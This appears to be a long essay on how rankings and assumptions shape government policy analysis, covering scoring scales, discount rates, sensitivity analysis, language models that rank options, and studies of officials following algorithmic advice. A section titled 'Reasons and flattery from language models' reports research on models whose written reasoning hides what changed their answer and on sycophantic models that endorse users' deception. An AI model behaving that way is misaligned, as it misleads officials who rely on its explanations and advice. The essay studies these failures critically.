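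The known remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the options. Analysts might decide that the scale for lives runs from 0 to 40 whatever anyone proposes. Adding D then changes neither the scale nor the order of the other options. The Government Analysis Function calls this a global scale, and one that depends on the options a local scale. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, also criticises local scales because they tend to exaggerate small differences. If the three heatwave plans cost £59 million, £60 million and £61 million, a local scale would still give the cheapest a 1 for cost and the most expensive a 0.

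Fixed scales stop the reversal, but the winner still depends on the weights. On a scale from 0 to 40 lives, a weight of 0.6 makes C the winner with or without D. A minister who meant to value a life at £9 million would need weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and A would then win with or without D. So whoever sets the weights has to know the scale. British guidance handles this with "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the step from the worst option to the best one matters to them. In the Green Book supplement's example of buying a family car, safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps to choose between them.

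In a workshop, the facilitator can ask the question again after someone adds an option. Software is more likely to use weights that somebody entered months ago on a settings page. A tool that searches the world's policies for ideas will also keep finding bad ones, and with local scales each bad one could change the order of the good ones. Deleting every option that is worse than another on every criterion would help only partly. If the fountains cost £39 million, they would be the cheapest option, so they would stay on the list and C would still overtake A.

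### When a language model does the ranking

An official could instead ask a language model which of the three heatwave plans is best. The model will rank them, probably with sensible reasons, but there is no w to look up. The trade-off between lives and money depends on the model's training and the wording of the question, and nobody can tell from the reply whether a life counted as £9 million or £4 million. If the official asks the model what weights it used, it will list some, but they may not be the ones that produced the ranking.

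Nesta ran into a version of this problem with Policy Atlas, its evidence tool. The developers first had a language model rate each document out of five stars against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. The ratings were inconsistent across document types, and they were hard to dispute because users couldn't tell how the tool had reached them.

Different models can also score the same text differently, even with a detailed rubric. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models to score how strongly each of five texts dealt with five goals, such as competition and national security. All the models got the same rubrics and a prompt meant to resemble what a busy policymaker would type. They agreed on the main goal of every text, but their scores differed a good deal. On civil and human rights, the European Union's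 Digital Markets Act got 29 out of 100 from GPT-5.2 and about 60 from Grok 4.1. On national security, the AI part of an American defence bill got about 39 from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71 from Gemini 3 Pro. A ministry that ranked bills by such scores could get a different list if it changed supplier. The test used a single prompt and models that have since been replaced, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

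The person who writes the prompt can also determine the options. In *Strengthening democracy*, Koshy and Mordue (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read the final debates on three Canadian bills, on carbon emissions, forced labour and online news, and recommend policies. They checked that each recommendation was based on something a member of parliament had said. But the prompt asked for three conservative policies and three liberal ones, so the output would be evenly split whatever the debate had been like. An idea that fitted neither camp was unlikely to make the list. Koshy and Mordue wanted distinct ideas, which was reasonable. They published the prompt, but a minister who saw only the six policies might mistake the even split for a finding about parliament.

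### Where the people went in an automated pipeline

A ranking needs criteria, which governments often find by reading consultation responses, reports and similar documents. A concern left out at that stage never becomes a criterion, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tested how much this early reading depends on the method. They used four methods to carry out a thematic analysis of 63 United Nations documents about AI, from 2017 to 2024. In thematic analysis, a reader labels passages with short "codes" and then groups the codes into themes. For example, an earlier paper on the same documents, Turobov, Coyle and Harding's *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), pairs the code "UN's Role in AI Governance" with a sentence in which the UN offers itself as a platform for discussion.

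*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026), a summary on the university's website, gives the 2026 results for four methods. Five experts read the documents by hand and caught assumptions and connections that the texts left unstated. A statistical model that looks for words that tend to occur together produced 14 rough topics using few resources, but without quotations to support them. A custom version of GPT-4, working with a written protocol, found 713 codes, each with a quotation, and the researchers built 12 themes from them. For the fourth method, a script sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions and saved the results in a spreadsheet.

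The script looked like full automation, but the model handled every document separately and returned 473 codes in 57 overlapping themes, too many to brief a minister on. Turobov and Coyle cut the themes to nine in two further passes, first merging themes and then resolving the remaining overlaps. They wrote the merging criteria themselves and checked the surviving themes against the quotations. They conclude that automation moves human judgement to the set-up and end of the pipeline, and that whoever writes the merging criteria "decides which themes exist". They also found no technical test for deciding which of the four methods a department should use.

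Merging themes can determine how much they count in a ranked list before anyone has debated it. If "human rights" and "ethics" are merged, they will probably become one criterion with one weight, whereas two separate criteria, each with its own weight, may together count for more.

All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights and security, so the choice of method didn't change everything. Some of the 2024 model's problems, such as its limit on long documents, are also out of date. The conclusion about human judgement describes what Turobov and Coyle did, and a department could do otherwise. A current model could also write the merging criteria, perhaps quite well, but then nobody in the department would have decided which themes exist unless someone read and approved the criteria. Turobov and Coyle want a named official to sign off on the method, and analysts to develop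 the themes after a model has done the first round of labelling.

### Four models read the same letters

Some American agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, already sort public comments with language models. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested how far the result depends on the model. They used 1,260 comments on a 2016 Department of Agriculture proposed rule that would have made shops that accept food stamps stock a wider range of food. They asked four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium) whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and what its main argument was, in one or two words, using five differently worded prompts for each model.

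The four models were good at telling support from opposition, with average accuracies between 92.67% and 95.60% on 150 comments that people had also labelled. They differed much more in the arguments and themes they found, so an agency that checked only how well they identified support and opposition would wrongly conclude that any of the four would do. The number of different arguments ranged from an average of 137 for Mistral to 237 for GPT-5.4. All four agreed on a comment's theme in only 1.4% of cases, and they gave 78.3% of the comments three or four different themes.

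That last figure probably overstates the disagreement. One comment that the study counts as a deep disagreement got labels such as "Reduced Access", "Food Access" and "Access Concerns", which most readers would call the same argument. The second part of the experiment is better evidence, because the models had to pick from 17 categories written earlier by human experts, so they couldn't differ just in wording. Full agreement rose to 29.9%. For 49% of the comments the models split between two categories, for 12.4% they chose three or four, and for the remaining 8.7% they disagreed on whether the writer was for or against the rule. Their choices matched the human labels between 41% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the mismatch arises because the list has separate entries for "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food".

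The choice of label can influence which policy changes officials consider. In one letter, a convenience store worker wrote that the shop sells more than groceries and that a fixed minimum of stock would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but an official who sees a long column of "small store burden" may think about exempting small shops, while one who sees "inventory waste" may think about changing the rule for fresh food.

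Najera and colleagues also had one person label 40 of the comments, then look at the models' labels and revise. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the revised labels matched something a model had suggested, and the other nine were new. GPT-5.4 and Gemini, given the same chance to revise, changed nine labels each and never introduced a new idea. This is thin evidence that people add something, since it comes from one annotator and one rule. The researchers' advice is still sensible: an agency can run several models and have its staff read the comments on which the models differ.

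### Human rankings have weights too

A minister who picks option A after a morning's discussion, and the adviser who recommended it, have also put a price on a life without working it out. Neither will have written down a weight such as 0.6, and if a journalist asks, both can say that they considered everything together. A formula seems more transparent by comparison, because anyone can read the weights, turn them into prices, and check whether the government used the same ones last year. Human reading is also not a fixed standard, as the annotator's 21 changed labels suggest.

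This is a good argument for using formulas, but not for having a language model do the ranking, because the weights would be at least as hidden as when a minister does it. Even publishing the weights may not get people to challenge them. Carvão and colleagues published theirs and invited disagreement. Their AI safety rubric, for example, gives testing 25% and whistleblower protection 10%. The 24 experts they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, and were much readier to argue about which items belonged on the list. Weights expressed as prices might have been easier to criticise than percentages.

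The process can keep most of its speed while the weights stay visible. A model can search for options and draft estimates, people can set the scales and weights, and a spreadsheet can do the sum or show the rankings for several sets of weights. Bringing the people together is the slow part. The Green Book supplement recommends at least half a day for all but the simplest cases, which is a short time for a decision worth £100 million.

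## How assumptions and uncertainty drop out of sight

An assumption is anything an analysis takes as given, and the weights in a ranking are only one example. The heatwave figures also depended on what somebody chose to count and what they believed about cause and effect, and few readers of a finished list would think to ask about either. Analysts usually mention the important assumptions in a caveat or footnote, or when the minister asks, but a ranked list has no obvious place for them.

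### Six kinds of assumption

Deciding whether to extend the rent supplement requires at least one assumption of each kind below. Here, a parameter is a number that someone enters into the model.

| Kind | In the rent case | What an analyst might say | What the ranked list shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An eviction is a case that reaches court | "This leaves out people who move in with relatives." | The word "evictions" |
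| Data coverage | Records cover only people who claimed | "We know nothing about tenants who never applied." | Nothing |
| Causal claim | The payment kept people in their homes | "Jobs were easy to find in those years, which may have helped." | The verb "prevents" |
| Parameter | Rents rise by 0% | "If landlords charge more, they get part of the money." | A total |
| Value | Every eviction counts the same | "You may care more about families." | The order of the options |
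| Prompt wording | "Should we extend the payment?" | "We could also process claims faster." | Nothing |

Someone who reads "prevents 2,000 evictions" can at least ask what counts as an eviction. But the list doesn't show missing data or the wording of the prompt, such as the NEH's use of "DEI" without a definition, so only a person who already knows about them would ask.

The definition of eviction can by itself decide which policy ranks higher. If only evictions in court records count, the extra £40 million for households without children prevents 800 evictions at £50,000 each, compared with about £17,000 each for families. But suppose families usually stay until a judge orders them out, while two childless tenants leave quietly for every one who goes to court. If the payment helps those tenants just as much, the extra money keeps 2,400 households in their homes, also at about £17,000 each,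 which removes the case for helping only families.

An experienced housing official would probably know about the quiet departures. A good language model might also list them if asked what court records miss.

### A first place that is right 57% of the time

Even with sensible assumptions, the estimates will be uncertain. Suppose two policies have estimated benefits of £10 million and £9 million. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £4 million, so the true figure lies within £4 million of the estimate about two times in three. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that nobody had a reason beforehand to favour either policy.

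The estimated difference is £1 million. Its standard deviation is √(4² + 4²), or about £5.66 million, because both errors contribute to it. The chance that the first policy is truly better is

P = Φ(1 / 5.66) = Φ(0.18) ≈ 0.57

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. The list shows a plain first and second place, and there is a 43% chance that they are the wrong way round. For 95% confidence, the gap between the two estimates would have to be about £9.3 million.

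A minister who must choose today should still take the first policy if the two are otherwise equal. But at 57% it makes sense to look for other differences, such as which policy would be easier to reverse. The minister can also use the uncertainty to work out how much is worth spending to find out more. Always knowing the better policy would gain £1.8 million on average over simply taking the first, so a £200,000 pilot might be worth running, but a £3 million one would not.

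The answer changes if the errors in the two estimates are correlated. If both use the same forecast of rents, for example, a mistake in the forecast would raise or lower both, and much of it would cancel out in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance that the first policy is better rises to 71%. The analyst who built the estimates knows what they share, but someone who has only the two totals can't work it out.

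Choosing the highest estimate from a long list also tends to overstate the value of the chosen policy. If ten policies are all truly worth £9 million, with independent errors of the same size as before, the highest estimate will be about £15 million on average, because the policy with the largest upward error ranks first. Statisticians can correct for this by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. Without that correction, a tool that searches the world for more options will also select policies that fall further short of their estimates.

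### How several doubts become one rating

Human advisers also leave out uncertainty when they brief ministers. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements in the intelligence behind Britain's entry into the Iraq war did not properly reflect how limited the evidence was. British intelligence analysts now express likelihood in a fixed vocabulary, the Probability Yardstick, and rate their confidence in the analysis.

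In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues asked how this system should handle intelligence that comes partly from AI. They describe a process that leaves less detail about the doubts at every step. An analyst starts with several technical measures, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data. The analyst reduces these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps determine the words the decision-maker reads.

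Busy people need something as simple as a rating. One official told the researchers that a report has gone wrong if it requires "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". But two reports can get the same middling rating for different reasons. One may come from a model that makes random mistakes, which a second source would probably catch. The other may come from a model trained on data from elections in a different country, and a second model with the same training data would repeat its errors. A minister who sees only the rating can't tell which kind of check to ask for.

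The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a threat to an election. The officials questioned these findings much harder than they would normally question intelligence, and wanted other supporting evidence. They trusted AI more to spot that something had happened than to say why. A minority asked for technical detail. Those who understood the detail led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant admitted, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

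Hughes and colleagues recommend giving everyone a plain assessment, providing technical notes to those who ask, and holding a short expert briefing before high-stakes decisions. This seems right, though the technical notes help only if someone reads them. The officials in the exercise knew that researchers were watching and that the findings came from AI. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less reassurance as AI becomes familiar, which may happen whether or not the findings are reliable enough to justify it.

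### One number in climate economics

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Results from most economic models of the time had supported a slow start. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of discount rate, which sets how much less a future pound is worth than a pound today.

*Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains that at a discount rate of 3%, £103 next year is worth £100 now. The choice of rate makes little difference over one year but a large one over a century. Damage of £1 million in a hundred years counts as about £249,000 today at Stern's preferred rate of 1.4%, and as about £7,600 at 5%.

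A standard formula for the rate is

r = ρ + αg

Here g is the forecast yearly growth of consumption per person, and α measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The last term, ρ, is pure time preference, the discount on a benefit simply because it comes later. Stern set ρ at 0.1% and α at 1, and expected growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The choice of ρ is mostly ethical, since a value near zero gives people born in 2100 almost the same weight as people alive now. So the discount rate looks like a technical parameter but contains a forecast and at least one moral judgement.

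In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's conclusions depended "decisively" on a near-zero ρ (the discount rate on future welfare) combined with a particular assumption about α (aversion to inequality between generations). Nordhaus had tested this in late 2006 with DICE, a much simpler climate model. With ρ starting at 3%, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon, and the best emissions cut for 2050 was 14%. With ρ at 0.1% and everything else unchanged, the best price was $159, and the best cut was already 50% in 2015.

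In a third run, Nordhaus kept ρ at 0.1% but raised α to 2.25, so that the model matched real interest rates and savings again. The price fell back to just under $20. Caring equally about future people therefore isn't enough to lead to Stern's advice, which also depends on how much one discounts benefits to people who will probably be richer. The discount rate also didn't fully explain Stern's price of $311, which was about twice the price in the second run. Nordhaus couldn't identify the reasons for the rest of the gap.

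Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, also doubted the low discount rate, but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they usually admitted.

American governments have disagreed over the same choice when setting the "social cost of carbon", the estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies have used it since 2008 to estimate the benefits of new rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives these values. The first two are in 2016 dollars, and the others are in 2020 dollars for emissions in 2030.

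| Estimate | Discount rate | Damage counted | Dollars per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2019 | 7% | US only | 1 |
| EPA, 2019 | 3% | US only | 8 |
| Interagency group, 2021 | 2.5% | World | 89 |
| EPA, 2023 | 2.5% | World | 140 |
| EPA, 2023 | 1.5% | World | 380 |

Newer research accounts for some of the increase, as the two values at 2.5% show. The choices of whose damage to count and how much weight to give the future account for more of it. E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* reported on the EPA's 2022 draft, in which lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raised the value from $120 to $340. Switching between the agency's three models of climate damage changed the value by less than a fifth.

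The social cost of carbon remains very uncertain even when everyone agrees on a discount rate. At 2%, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* gives an average of $185, with a 5% to 95% range of $44 to $413. The estimate also depends on future government policy. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which uses a 2023 version of DICE, puts the cost at $66 in its baseline and $50 under the policy that is optimal in the model.

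In May 2025 a White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), told agencies to stop using the figure unless the law requires it. The memo repeated the President's complaint about "logical deficiencies" and "politicization". A number that goes from $8 to $140 or more after a change of president is open to the charge of politicization. According to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025), the budget office expected "few to none" cases in which agencies would still have to put a price on emissions. But an agency that leaves the damage out of its calculation has in effect priced it at zero, which is lower than any estimate in the table.

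People could have this argument because the rate was a number they could find and replace, but a language model's ranking of climate policies may not contain such a number.

### Reasons and flattery from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and often good ones. But a model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing text that fits what came before. That process doesn't guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. When they aren't, researchers call the explanation unfaithful.

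In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, and exam questions with planted hints are an artificial test. Still, ministers often include their own opinions in their prompts, and these are the same kind of hint.

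The professor's remark worked partly because of sycophancy, which the judge also suspected in ChatGPT's answers about the NEH grants. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers on personal questions. The models endorsed what the user had done 50% more often than the humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in its experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. The 50% figure may not apply to policy advice, but the models that officials use were trained in the same way.

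Suppose one official asks a chatbot, "Why would a longer rent supplement protect families?" and another asks, "How can we justify the cost of a longer rent supplement?" Each may get a fluent case for the view they started with. They will notice if they compare answers, but a minister who asks alone has no second answer to compare. Human advisers flatter ministers too, but a minister can usually guess why a junior official agrees with everything, while a chatbot has no obvious reason to please anyone.

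An unfaithful explanation can still contain sound arguments, which officials can check on their merits. But they shouldn't treat it as a record of why one option came first. To find that out, they have to change the question and see how the ranking changes.

### Testing the assumptions

Nordhaus's three runs were a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the recommendation changes. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time, which is quick but can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose the minister will pay up to £25,000 to prevent an eviction, so extending the supplement to childless tenants, at £50,000 per eviction prevented, is too expensive. Counting some of the quiet departures might raise the number of evictions prevented from 800 to 1,200, which would lower the cost to about £33,000 each. Alternatively, many tenants might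 find work and leave the scheme early, which would lower its total cost from £40 million to £28 million, or £35,000 per eviction prevented. Either change alone leaves the cost above the minister's limit, but both together lower it to about £23,000, and the recommendation changes to extending the supplement.

Ten assumptions with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations. A spreadsheet model can run them all, and analysts can run a random sample on a slower model. The computing costs little, and most of the expense is the time of people who know which assumptions are shaky and how far each could plausibly vary.

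AI can do much of this work more cheaply. It can write the code, run the combinations and suggest assumptions that an analyst has forgotten. If a language model ranked the plans, an official can ask it to rank them again with the options in another order, the minister's opinion left out, or one plan's price doubled. If doubling a plan's price doesn't move it down the list, cost probably had little to do with its rank, even if the model's explanation cites cost. Fifty such runs cost far less than a day of an analyst's time. The answer can still be wrong, though, because all fifty may share the same gap in the data.

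In *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and several colleagues proposed "sensitivity auditing" because they thought testing a model's numbers wasn't enough. An audit also examines how people use the model. The title compares obscure models with the Latin that elites once used to keep others from understanding them. According to *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017), an audit covers motives, power relations, hidden assumptions and norms. Its first rule is to check whether a model's mathematics clarifies an issue or obscures it. Auditors also look for people who understate uncertainty to promote a policy, or exaggerate it to block one.

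In the rent case, an auditor would ask who wanted the estimate, why the analyst chose court records, and who gains if everyone assumes that rents won't rise. Answering these questions takes interviews, access to old drafts, and someone willing to antagonize the department. A language model could read the drafts and list suspicious choices within minutes, but it would have trouble finding out what people agreed in a meeting without minutes. Opponents of a policy can also abuse the method, because they can always find another motive to question.

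### Someone's name beside each assumption

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide to the quality of British government analysis, already covers much of this. It recommends keeping an assumptions log that records how much each assumption affects the result, how reliable it is, who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. In the rent case, "rents rise by 0%" would have its own line with a name beside it, so an official who disagreed would know whom to contact.

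The guide also requires someone other than the analyst to check every analysis, even on small jobs where one person may fill several roles. It defines analysis broadly enough to cover a chatbot's answer to a minister, so in principle a second person should check that answer, but the minister may not think of a conversation as analysis. For AI and other models whose workings users can't see, the guide puts more weight on testing the outputs, on subject experts, and on regular checks that the model still behaves as expected. The regular checks matter because a supplier can update a model overnight, and earlier tests may then no longer apply.

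All this takes staff time, so the Government Analysis Function wants the effort to match the risk. Simple work with little influence on a decision doesn't need months of checking. If there is no time for proper checks, the analyst should say so in a short statement that goes with the results. Some mistakes still get through. The Department for Education made an error in its school funding figures for 2024-25 that its checks missed, then commissioned and published an independent review of the error.

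AI could draft the log from an analyst's code and notes, which would remove the dullest part of the job. It could also do a first round of checking. Officials who spoke to Hughes and colleagues suggested using AI to challenge human assessments, and using one model to challenge another's output. The sign-off is harder to automate, because its purpose is to make a particular person consider whether they believe the assumption.

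### Plans that survive bad forecasts

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for cases where nobody can defend one forecast over another. Analysts test each option in many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than picking the best option for the most likely future. The three heatwave plans can illustrate this, with invented numbers of lives saved per year.

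| Future | A: cooling in hospitals and care homes | B: nurse visits | C: shutters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Power cuts during heatwaves | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Shortage of nurses | 40 | 22 | 20 |

Plan A saves the most lives in two futures out of three and would probably top a ranked list, but it fails badly if the power goes out. If the minister wants to save at least 20 lives a year whatever happens, plan A doesn't qualify and plan B looks best. Someone may also suggest adding generators to plan A, an idea that wouldn't come up if everyone had seen only the forecast. The method's main attraction is probably that it helps people find weaknesses they can fix.

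A real study uses hundreds or thousands of futures, and software searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. Such a study can take months, because it needs a model that runs quickly and people to argue about which futures to include. The result still depends on assumptions. Someone chose the threshold of 20 lives, and anyone who adds enough disasters to the table can make every ambitious plan look reckless. A minister may also reasonably decide that power cuts are too unlikely to justify giving up ten lives a year.

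Here too, AI could reduce the work of building the model and inventing futures, perhaps enough for departments to use the method on ordinary decisions. The minister and the advisers would still have to decide which failures they can accept. It is also uncertain how people will use the extra information. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that is planning experiments on this, says it is "unclear" how analysts engage with the uncertainty information that AI models give them, and how much it affects their trust.

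## How officials respond to algorithmic advice: the evidence

Ministers and their staff have only recently begun to get advice from AI, but other public servants have worked with algorithms for years. Judges, job-centre clerks and child-protection workers use software that scores or categorises people and leaves the decision to the official. Researchers have compared the software's output with the officials' decisions, and in a few cases with what happened to the people concerned. The tools in the older studies are far simpler than a current language model, so those results are mainly of historical interest. Newer experiments test chatbots, but hardly any involve policy.

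Officials can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs and ignoring it otherwise, which can lead to both mistakes. Researchers often count overrides, decisions that depart from the system's recommendation, but the count means little unless they also know how often the recommendation was wrong.

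Decades of research on people who supervise machines have found automation bias in experts as well as novices, but few researchers had looked for it in public offices. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little about automation bias. They found some evidence of selective adherence. They also noticed that officials sometimes use algorithms they distrust and ignore ones they trust, so surveys of attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour.

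### Deference in Poland, and three Dutch experiments

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles on the basis of a short interview. The profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change it, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They were probably approving profiles without examining them, since software relying on a short questionnaire is unlikely to have been right more than 99% of the time. Clerks had little time for each person, and some worried about having to justify a change to a supervisor. The figure may overstate how often they deferred to the software, though, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could also have entered slightly different answers, which would not have counted as an override.

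In an experiment, the researcher decides what the advice is, which makes it easier to tell deference from agreement. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three such experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In both the first experiment, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. That is evidence against a special trust in machines, but comparing the two groups would not reveal a tendency to accept advice from any source.

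The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a minority that many Dutch people stereotype negatively. Again it made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them, and it found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public in other ways, or may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

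In an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, *‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Explaining the recommendations didn't raise their trust. Officers who respond this way will probably reject some bad advice, but a fair system will also do little to correct their prejudices.

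### Judges and risk scores

A risk score can change an official's decision even if the official doesn't follow it exactly. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to take the role of officials and decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans. Seeing a risk score helped participants predict risk more accurately, but it also changed how they used their predictions. In the court task, they reacted more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid.

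In effect, the score led participants to give more weight to risk, although nobody had told them to and they might not have agreed to it if asked. Judges are also supposed to consider the defendant's liberty, job and family, but participants saw a number only for risk.

Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using the records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges set bail differently at first, but they released only slightly more people before trial, and the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also went up.

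A before-and-after comparison like Stevenson's can mix the effect of a score with the effects of other changes in the same years. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, avoided this problem by randomizing whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the score. Across nearly 1,900 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for high-risk men. The trial covered only one judge, and another might have responded differently.

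### Child protection: four counties

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether officials notice wrong advice. Staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score for each family. They make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to Allegheny County (2024), and the investigators who visit the families never see the score.

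For a time the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. The call screeners had started to take the scores into account, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. They could read the family's records and the caller's account themselves, so they had a good chance of noticing a score that didn't fit, though they might have missed an error that the records couldn't reveal.

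In a Colorado trial, children appear to have been better off when officials could see an algorithm's risk score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the randomized trial, which covered 4,681 children over 17 months in one of the state's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance was below 0.5% for a child with a score of 1 and 48% for one with a score of 20. The teams did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

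Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. On the same index, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than other children. The evidence for the drop in the index is only moderately strong, since a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the tool did nothing. The largest effect, a 60% fall in the share of children with the worst hospital records, comes from a test that Grimon and Mills hadn't planned.

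With the score, the teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those who weren't. They still investigated about 30% of reports, and no more of the high-scoring children than they did without it, so they weren't simply following the score. The software used the family's history but no information from the new report. Judging from the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of that history let workers pay more attention to what the caller had just said. They estimate that following the score automatically would have worked less well, but they couldn't test this directly because the law didn't allow an algorithm to decide alone.

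The trial's results on race are also somewhat reassuring. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the Black children whose predicted risk was low, without a noticeable rise in harm. But Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, so this result is tentative.

Another Colorado county, Douglas, had a similar tool from the same research centre, and it changed almost nothing. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports, some with a score and some without. When a score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. Workers ignored scores in the middle of the range; one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they looked for reasons it was wrong, saying that the software gave too much weight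 to the past or to a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances.

Some of these objections were fair, because the software couldn't take the new report into account. But the workers raised them only against scores they disliked. Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no statistical link between the scores and the teams' decisions. The workers knew they were being recorded, which may have affected what they said.

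The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the teams saw the score after hearing the report but before discussing what to do. The teams in Douglas County looked at it after reaching a first decision, which they may then have wanted to defend.

In a fourth county, Northampton, supervisors' decisions did move towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, the children with the highest predicted risk got more services and more foster placements, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, with no sign that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports are weaker evidence that children were safer than fewer injuries would be, because a child in foster care has left the home that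 a teacher or neighbour might report.

### Does it help to require a human check?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the kind of oversight most of them require. Officials accept wrong advice, reject right advice and introduce their own biases when they override it. The requirement may then do harm, because an agency can use a check that doesn't work to justify a dubious algorithm. The official who was supposed to catch the algorithm's errors also gets the blame for them.

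Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's proposal.

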